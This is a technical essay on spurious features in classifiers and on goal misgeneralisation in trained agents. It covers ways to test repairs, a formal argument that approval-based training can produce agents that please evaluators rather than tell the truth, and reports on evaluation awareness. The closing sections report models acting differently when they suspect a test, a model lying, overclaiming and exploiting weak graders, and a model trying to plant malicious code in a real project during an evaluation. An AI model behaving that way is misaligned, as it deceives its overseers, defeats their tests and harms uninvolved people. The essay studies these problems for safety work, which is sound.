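### Writing the assumption down

A useful statement of an assumption separates testable factual claims from decisions about what the model is for. For the pneumonia detector, "networks learn the metal token before they learn the signs of disease" is a testable claim, and "the detector should ignore the token" is a decision.

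Evidence for the factual claim can come from experts, other datasets or knowledge of how the data were collected. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images whose real photographs had all passed through one online service, while the synthetic images came from an image generator's interface. Traces of the processing revealed the label in both the training and test sets, so test accuracy could not expose the problem. Anyone who knew where the files came from could have suspected it.

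A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. List the cues the model might use, meaning features that may or may not be spurious, and state which ones it should use.
2. Count the training examples on which these cues point to different labels. If there are none, rule out reweighting and any search for early mistakes.
3. Choose an assumption that has outside evidence, and record both before running the repair.
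4. Run the checks described below, before and after the repair.
5. If anyone can label new inputs, start with those on which two repairs disagree.

| Situation | Assumption | Outside evidence to look for | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training set has exceptions that nobody has marked | The network learns the spurious feature first | Networks learned a similar feature first on other data | The early mistakes are mostly wrong labels |
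| The model makes mistakes on held-out data | Whatever leads it to give differently labelled examples the same answer is spurious | The labels are accurate | The shared features include the intended one |
| Someone can find or make a few exceptions | A small balanced set represents the task | The set covers the settings the model will meet | Accuracy falls on a fresh batch of exceptions |
| The model has readable internal features | People can recognise the irrelevant ones | Experts agree on which to remove | Changing the cue still changes the output after the repair |
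| None of these | The intended rule is simpler | It was simpler on similar tasks | The preferred rule changes with the architecture |

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) makes the assumption about held-out mistakes. If a model labels both a waterbird and a landbird on water as "waterbird", the method looks for what the two pictures share, such as the water, and trains the model not to use it. Methods based on mistakes need held-out data that contain exceptions, such as landbirds on water. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) notes that Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments meet this condition but that more general settings rarely do.

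### Planting a cue

To test a repair, a developer can add an artificial cue to the training data, such as a small tag that appears mostly on one class, train a model that relies on it, and run the repair. The developer can add the tag to any test image or leave it off, so labelled exceptions to the pattern are easy to make.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used planted cues to test methods for detecting spurious features, and found that the methods did not work when the user did not know the cue. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images. The datasets were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They measured each model's reliance on a cue with a spurious score,

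P(f(x + cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j),

where x is an image without the cue and j is the class that the cue accompanied in training. The score is the chance that adding the cue switches the model's answer to j. They counted a model as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then tried heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an answer, scores for concepts named in advance, and rankings of influential training examples. The heatmaps also raised false alarms. They compared heatmaps for the dog photographs with a map of the tag alone, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for normal models.

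Two hundred people also rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. It fell to 2 only when participants saw concept scores and had been told about possible cues. People testing a detection method should therefore not know which cue the developer planted.

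A repair that removes one planted cue may still fail on a different one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repair methods on artificial and natural spurious features. Most of the datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each rare group.

The methods included DFR and Group DRO. P-ClArC removes the direction in the activations that represents the spurious feature, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to that direction. CFKD alters each image until the model's prediction changes. A teacher then decides whether the correct label has changed too, and CFKD trains the model on the altered images whose correct label stayed the same.

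The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups. All the methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness (artificial) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile | Strength of a watermark (artificial) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
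| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer, with only one rare group | Hospital's colour tint | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

CFKD was by far the best on background brightness but achieved nothing on the tissue images in the last row, where DFR was the best. A developer who had tested both methods only on background brightness would have chosen the wrong one for the tissue images. Planting several cues, including one about as hard to detect as the suspected cue, is safer. The comparison also favoured CFKD, because DFR reused training images that the network had mostly memorised, while CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which is a source of shifted data.

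The tiny validation sets made it hard to choose settings. A model that guesses on the four rare validation images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right. Among 20 such models, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will. A planted cue provides far more validation images, but the best settings for it may not suit the real cue. For P-ClArC, the best layer to edit differed even between two versions of the blond-hair data.

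Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps to find groups without labels. It worked well for background brightness. For the watermark, only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces it put in the rare group belonged there, and for gender it found no usable groups. The researchers knew which feature they were looking for, so a developer who didn't know the feature would probably do worse.

Planted cues can also be easier to detect than natural ones. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested an audit for spurious criteria in preference data. The audit's statistical tests caught both versions of a planted token but only 6 of 68 criteria known to be nuisances. A separate step judged the criteria by their meaning and labelled them incidental.

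### Swapping the roles

Another check is to treat the spurious feature as the intended one and repeat the repair. If the method receives no information about this change, it should fail in one of the two cases, as EIIL did on MCOLOR, where colour is the intended feature. If a method succeeds in both cases, the developer should find out what information identified the intended feature. It may have come from a validation set.

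When the correlation is complete and there are two classes, swapping the intended and spurious features requires no retraining, because the training labels stay the same. If a repaired model's prediction matches the bird in 80% of pictures with a conflicting background, it matches the background in the other 20%. The swap is a more informative check for methods that use human judgement or a balanced set. For these methods, the developer should give the judges the opposite task, or relabel the balanced set by the other feature, and see whether the repair now keeps that feature.

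When the correlation is partial, the developer has to relabel the exceptions and train again. The relabelled data should contain some label errors if the real data do. If every new label follows the background exactly, a method that upweights early mistakes still trains the model to use the background, so the swap can look harmless. With label errors like those in MCOLOR, the early mistakes are mostly noise, and upweighting them can remove the intended feature. Zheng and colleagues' method would probably have the same problem, because a model that correctly relied on colour would give the same answer to digits that share a colour but have different labels.

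In Delzer and Bender's study, the blond-hair data come closest to a natural swap, because the intended feature is fairly simple and the spurious one, gender, is complex. The unrepaired model relied less on the spurious feature here than in the two artificial cases, but most repairs barely helped. SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour, which the researchers had not meant to test. The comparison is only suggestive, because a real swap would keep the same images and exchange the roles of the two features.

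### Comparing two repairs

A developer who cannot decide between two assumptions can repair the model under each and compare the two models' predictions on new, unlabelled inputs. The difference between the models' accuracies can't exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 3%, the worse model's average accuracy is at most three percentage points lower on inputs like these.

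The harm to a small group can be much larger. On the Waterbirds training set, two models could disagree about every waterbird on land and still agree on 98.8% of all pictures. The developer should therefore look at the inputs on which the models disagree as well as count them. If the models disagree on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such input. A person can then label a few of these inputs, as in DivDis.

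*UNMASK* makes a comparison of this kind, although with labelled data, by repairing a toxicity classifier with two different lists of cues. One list contained only insults, while the other also included words for religious, racial and other groups. The repair method trained a small model on the listed cues and had the main model learn what those cues did not explain.

Worst-group accuracy was 69.3% with the insults and 66.0% with the broader list. The broader list gave higher accuracy on harmless comments that mentioned any of eight demographic groups, but lower accuracy on toxic comments that mentioned them. The choice between these repairs depends partly on whether it is worse to flag a harmless comment or to miss a toxic one.

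Agreement between two repaired models does not show that either is right, since both may rely on a third cue that nobody has considered.

### Editing the input

The most direct check is to change only the suspected cue in an input and see whether the output changes. This works even when the cue is perfectly correlated with the label in the training data, because the edit creates an input that the training set lacks.

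*UNMASK* automates this check for text. In its main test, BERT and RoBERTa, two language models, had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Of 625 suggestions, this step and the removal of duplicates and faulty programs left ten.
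3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms the removal, and another language model checks the label.
4. The researchers measure the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label. They count a cue as used if the probability drops by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant at the 1% level.

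By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the cues. The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue predicts its label in the data, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change on BERT, points | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
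| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

Neither model appeared to use the cue with the strongest association in the data. The paper takes this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a correlation in its data, which is true in general, but this cue is a weak example. Removing it lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation did, and the main difference is that only 27 pairs were available for this cue. Detecting an effect of this size 80% of the time at the 1% significance level would take nearly 120 pairs, so the developer should treat such a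 result as inconclusive.

The edits also have to remove the cue and preserve the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 98 removed the cue and 94 preserved the label. An edit can still change other things, and the procedure often removes several cues at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

On film reviews, removing any of the 13 cues tested, such as "excellent" or "terrible", had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the model had learned to ignore them. The edits had to keep the review's sentiment, though, so they may have replaced one word of praise with another. The model did not depend on those particular words, but it may still have relied on praise in general.

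After a repair, the developer should repeat the edits and try editing other cues. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, removing one trace of the images' origin only made the detector rely on another. If the cue is limited to a few words, removing them can itself be the repair. For example, deleting gendered words from biographies worked as well as SHIFT.

### Deciding whether the feature was unwanted

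These checks can show whether a model uses a feature and whether a repair removes it, but not whether it should be removed. *UNMASK* leaves that judgement to GPT-4o, which it prompts to list patterns that correlate with the labels but are not logically necessary for the task. For toxic comments, the list included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these insults from comments lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest effect of the ten cues.

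BERT responds to insults, but a developer who wants to filter abusive comments may consider that correct. Edits that removed mentions of race or ethnicity lowered the probability by 46.3 points, and most developers would probably object more to that effect, even though it is smaller. Adebayo and colleagues likewise conclude that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes expertise in the subject.

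## When training cannot tell two goals apart

The problem also arises for agents, which choose actions instead of labels. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards certain outcomes and adjusts the agent to earn more reward. The goal a trained agent pursues is called its learned goal. A proxy goal is the counterpart of a spurious feature. Pursuing it earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in training, but leads to different behaviour in other situations. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation remains competent but pursues a proxy goal.

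The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right end and usually ignored the coin.

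The number of coins collected can hide this failure, because many coins lie on the agent's route. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The paper suggests the ordinary agent may have done better only because it learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also found two different proxies within one agent. Their training method used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall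 and the actor had learned to move right.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels distinguished the two goals and made agents much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere.

### A definition and a lemma

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version of the problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and S is the set of conditions available for training, such as ways of generating levels. For a reward function U, write Opt(U, σ) for the set of policies that earn the highest expected reward under condition σ. The training environment is ambiguous between U and another reward function Ũ if

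Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S.

When training cannot tell two goals apart, the situation is equivalent to complete correlation. In CoinRun, U rewards reaching the coin and Ũ rewards reaching the right end. If the coin is always at the right end, the same policies are best for both.

Lemma 1 assumes that the environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ, and that the training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for U throughout S. It also assumes that, under some condition outside S, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly as measured by U. It follows that training may output an agent that pursues Ũ outside S.

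The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so training may output it. Outside S, it performs very badly as measured by U.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which already allows every agent that performs perfectly in training. The lemma shows that some of these agents have the wrong goal, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

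Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when two goals are not exactly ambiguous in training. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. "Collect keys" and "open chests" do not have the same best policies in training, since an agent could collect every key and never open a chest, but collecting keys was a good enough proxy for agents to learn it.

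### Checking code that the evaluator cannot check

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. They want to train an AI system to report its own best guess, including about things its developers cannot observe. In one of their examples, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training code, and the agent earns reward when its answer matches the engineer's label. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer the engineer would give.

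Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the engineer makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that the agent can tell from its inputs when the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose 90% of the programs with a certain subtle pattern are broken, but the engineer approves 80% of them. For these programs, "correct" earns reward 80% of the time and "broken" only 20%. Every agent that maximises reward will therefore say "correct", even if its best guess is that the code is broken. Under the theorem, every fully capable agent is dishonest, given some technical conditions, including that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.

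Random labeling errors do not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 5% of all programs at random, the true answer still matches the label 95% of the time, so answering truthfully remains the best strategy.

Developers could avoid learnable mistakes by training only on code that the engineer can judge perfectly, which is the case Theorem 5.2 covers. This removes the guarantee of dishonesty, but "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" then earn the same reward on every training example. The two goals differ on harder code that would fool the engineer, and the training data no longer includes any. By Lemma 1, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may then output the evaluation simulator.

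### What breaks the tie

The argument now depends on whether training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". They state in their abstract that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but their theorem applies only to indifferent strategies. The theorem is therefore about what developers can be sure of. A method could produce honest agents every time and still count as indifferent if the developers didn't know that it would.

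When two goals fit the training data equally well, the inductive bias of training determines which one the model learns. Knowing that bias could give developers grounds for confidence that the model learned the intended goal. But as with features in Lin and colleagues' theorem, no single bias could favor the intended goal in every case.

Experiments give conflicting evidence about how predictable the bias is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of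 channel was arbitrary. Retraining with only a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. For these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

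Brown and Young also predict these preferences from the training history. In the simplest case, with one training object g and no initial preferences, their model gives another object φ the score

(1/τ) · (φ · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg),

where φ and g list the objects' features, the matrix S describes how strongly the network learns each feature, and a smaller τ means a firmer preference. Suppose that shape has a strength of 2 and colour a strength of 1, and that the features do not interact. These strengths are squared in SSᵀ, so after training on a red cross, a blue cross scores 4/5 of 1/τ and a red ring scores 1/5. If τ is 0.25, the scores are 3.2 and 0.8, and the odds of choosing the blue cross are e^2.4, or about 11 to 1.

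The fitted model also predicted the preferences of agents with kinds of training history not used to fit it. This is good evidence that training favors some goals over others in practice. But Brown and Young used one random seed for each training history, so they did not directly measure the variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. They also studied only one type of network in one kind of maze.

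Simplicity may be another tie-breaker. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealised Bayesian learner that, after n episodes, favours policies with a low value of

n · G + λ log n.

G is the policy's regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible. λ measures the policy's complexity from the shape of the regret function around it. A simple policy with some regret can be favored when n is small, but a more complex policy with less regret is favored once n is large enough.

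The test used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, and the estimate of λ rose.

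If the cheese were always in the corner, "go up or left" and "go to the cheese" would both have zero regret and differ only in the λ log n term. The formula would then favour the simpler policy, which here is the proxy, by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. Further training would therefore strengthen the preference, whereas under the simplicity prior described earlier, more data of the same kind leaves the odds unchanged. The result is only suggestive for real agents, because Elliott and colleagues leave open how their idealised learner relates to ordinary gradient-based training.

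### What behaviour can rule out

Developers who do not know which goal an agent learned in training could try to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can learn this way. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training, and that the agent chooses whatever is best according to the model. At first they also assume that the observer knows the agent's goal.

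In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The developers want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had in the training data. Two internal models fit the training data exactly but disagree about the new patients.

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, under either model | 40% | 60% |
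| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

The agent would choose treatment 1 under one model and treatment 0 under the other, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

The data limit how much the agent could prefer either treatment. Among the 40% of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, all did well on treatment 1 and half did well on treatment 0. This contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure, so those patients could contribute anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The total advantage is therefore between −0.4 and +0.8. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the whole range were above zero, which requires the relevant blood pressure to have been common in training or the known difference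 to be large.

If the agent knows that something about the patients has changed but the observer has no information about how, the range for treatment 1's advantage extends from −1 to +1, and the observer can rule out nothing. The same happens when the agent may be pursuing a proxy whose relation to the intended outcome is unknown. If at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by the developers' measure are also good by the agent's, the range narrows to −0.64 to +0.82, so either treatment could still be better.

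Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds can tighten when the agent's model is also accurate in other environments where experimenters have fixed some of the relevant variables. For developers, this again means collecting data under changed conditions.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to find the informative conditions automatically. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the intended one. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare distinguishing levels have little effect. If they make up 1% of training and rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the intended goal in all of them lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce an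 agent with the wrong goal.

Elliott and colleagues' formula shows how much the rarity of distinguishing levels could matter. Suppose the intended policy's λ is 10 higher than the proxy's, and the proxy has an average regret of 0.5 on distinguishing levels. The idealised learner switches to the intended policy after about 1,500 episodes if these levels make up 10% of training, and after about 250,000 if they make up 0.1%.

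Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy π that minimises

max over level distributions Λ of E[best possible reward in the level − reward earned by π].

An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. If the agent loses reward by ignoring the cheese on 1% of levels, the adversary can choose those levels every time, so the problem gets full weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward after deployment, for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

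The experiments tested the idea in three grid worlds. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying training distribution, with additional tests at 0% and 100%.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
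| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The adversary keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL remained robust in all three worlds whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero, even at one in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact value of the highest possible reward for each level.

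Without that information, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance in levels that distinguish the two goals, so the adversary underestimated the regret in those levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The results at a share of zero show why the method needs distinguishing levels to exist. If none ever appears, an adversary that can only replay levels has none to select. The standard version of ACCEL had the same problem because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When its edits could do this, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL created its own shifted data and could prevent goal misgeneralisation even from a share of zero.

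Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This is easy to arrange in a game, where a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but much harder for the code-checking agent if the engineer's verdict is the only source of reward. An evaluation simulator always matches the verdict, so it has no regret on any program. An honest agent loses reward whenever the engineer is wrong, and the adversary would choose exactly those programs, filling the training data with the learnable mistakes that Theorem 5.1 describes. Minimax-regret training would therefore favour the evaluation simulator.

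## Which assumptions would hold for learned goals

Approval is harder to remove as a proxy goal than "run to the right" is in CoinRun. A CoinRun agent that runs to the right loses reward when the coin is moved, but a model that simulates its evaluator keeps getting full reward as long as the evaluator controls the reward. Each of the four assumptions behind feature repair has a counterpart for goals, and all four are hard to satisfy when the proxy goal is approval.

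### Which goal does an agent learn first?

Applied to goals, Just Train Twice assumes that an agent pursues the proxy goal first and loses reward wherever the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. If this holds, developers could find the low-reward episodes and repeat them more often in training.

The simulated mouse that Elliott and colleagues studied fits this pattern, but its early habit of heading for the corner reduced its reward only because the cheese was usually somewhere else.

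Brown and Young chose the order in which their agents learned two goals. They found that the agents kept valuing features of the first object even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more after the second stage, and they learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

One explanation comes from their model of how preferences develop, in which each stage of training moves the agent's preferences roughly as far as needed to give the training object a target score. If the agent already values one of the object's features, the other feature needs to contribute less to that score. Suppose the target score is 4 and, as in the earlier example with the red cross, shape accounts for four fifths of any change and colour for one fifth.

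| Feature | Score after red ring only | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| Ring | 3.20 | 2.56 | 3.20 |
| Red | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

An object's score is the sum of its features' scores. In the middle column, the red cross scores 4.64 and the red ring 4.00, so the agent would choose the cross about 65% of the time, even though the ring was the last object to earn it reward. Training in the opposite order makes the agent prefer the ring.

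The goal an agent learns first can therefore be the intended one. Developers might start by rewarding a language model for answers they can check, and later for answers they can only judge by how convincing they sound. If the model learned to be correct in the first stage, a method that treated the early goal as the unwanted one would remove the wrong goal. Brown and Young's results also raise the possibility that developers could protect an intended goal by choosing the order of training. However, their agents pursued coloured shapes in mazes, which is weak evidence about whether a language model learns to seek approval before or after it learns to be correct.

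### Approval leaves no errors to find

Just Train Twice relies on a set of training errors, and that set is empty for an agent that aims at approval and can predict its evaluator. When an agent learns from an evaluator's verdicts, an answer counts as wrong only if the evaluator rejects it, and this agent never gives such an answer. This problem matters more than the order of learning.

The agent will make some mistakes because it lacks skill, but these do not reveal which goal it has learned. An agent that misreads a difficult program would give the same wrong answer whether it was trying to be right or to please the engineer who checks its work.

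Suppose two agents judge 10,000 programs, and both can tell which programs work and what the engineer will say about them. The table shows how many of their answers the engineer would reject.

| Agent | Engineer always right | Engineer wrong about 3% of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer | 0 | 300 |
| Gives the engineer's answer | 0 | 0 |

Upweighting the truthful agent's errors would do harm. If developers repeated each of the 300 rejected answers 20 times, the copies would make up 38% of the new training set, and each would reward the agent for agreeing with a mistake.

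The method could still remove cruder proxies. An agent might learn early on that long or confident answers usually win approval, but an evaluator who isn't always swayed by length or confidence will reject some of them. Training harder on the rejected answers would make the agent rely less on these features. But it would also make the agent better at predicting what the evaluator will accept, which doesn't help if the developers want correct answers.

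To find cases where approval and correctness differ, developers need a form of shifted data: information the evaluator lacked when giving the verdict, such as a record of which approved programs later failed.

### Trusted tests

For learned goals, the equivalent of a balanced validation set is a set of trusted tests, which are tasks where the developers know the right answer but the evaluator would approve a different one.

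Developers can create such tests by withholding information from the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams at "no wind", and the agent learns that it has jammed. If the evaluator sees only the station's report, an approval-seeking agent will answer "no wind", while a truthful one will estimate the wind from the other measurements. A second station nearby can supply the right answer. If the gauge is jammed for 40 days and the second station records wind on 30 of them, those 30 days are trusted tests.

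Facts that people cannot observe now may also become observable later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Developers could ask an agent about something nobody has measured yet, and check the answer once someone has. Having the same data as the agent is not always enough. In another of their examples, a drone streams all its laser measurements to a person who cannot interpret them.

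An agent that fails a test may have the right goal but lack the ability to do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well their agents pursued the proxy goal, which they never used in training. In the game with keys and chests, the levels that separated the two goals had at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The agents' success at collecting keys showed that they had kept their skills and were using them for the proxy. Developers could check whether the weather agent's wrong answers matched what the evaluator believed.

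Trusted tests can cover only questions that the developers can somehow answer. But developers most need an honest agent for questions that nobody can check, and good behaviour on checkable questions is evidence of good behaviour on these only if the agent treats both kinds alike.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. If it recognises every trusted test, the goals "do what the developers intend" and "do what the developers intend when they are testing" earn the same score on all of them. The validation set then has the same problem as the original training data, because it contains no example on which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

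The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before companies release them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

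Given this figure, developers cannot assume that such a model will mistake a test for ordinary use. They would also need to know whether the model concluded it was in a test, whether it acted differently as a result, and how often it considers the same possibility in ordinary use, none of which the figure shows. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it considers that it might be in a test, and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it considers this in 96% of test runs, the developers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of them. That result is accurate if the model also considers it in 96% of ordinary use, but if it does so in only 10%, the true rate is 45%.

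Other evidence bears more directly on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, cheated much less, while its predecessor's cheating barely changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour.

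| Source | Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网科技 | Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Runs in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |
| cheema | Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts with a score of 6 or more, which links the awareness to a concrete choice | 43% |
| peralice | Fable 5.2 | Cheating without and with the added line | 34% and 7% |
| peralice | Fable 5.1 | Cheating without and with the added line | 57% and 53% |

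The first two results measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong. Even the second does not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about the direction and size of the effect.

The comparison by peralice measures an effect, but only for one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Another observation in the post is more worrying for trusted tests. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the tasks built to tempt it, and its cheating rate averaged about 10% across the whole set, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer who looked only at the overall cheating rate would have overestimated the improvement.

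A failed test is somewhat easier to interpret. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

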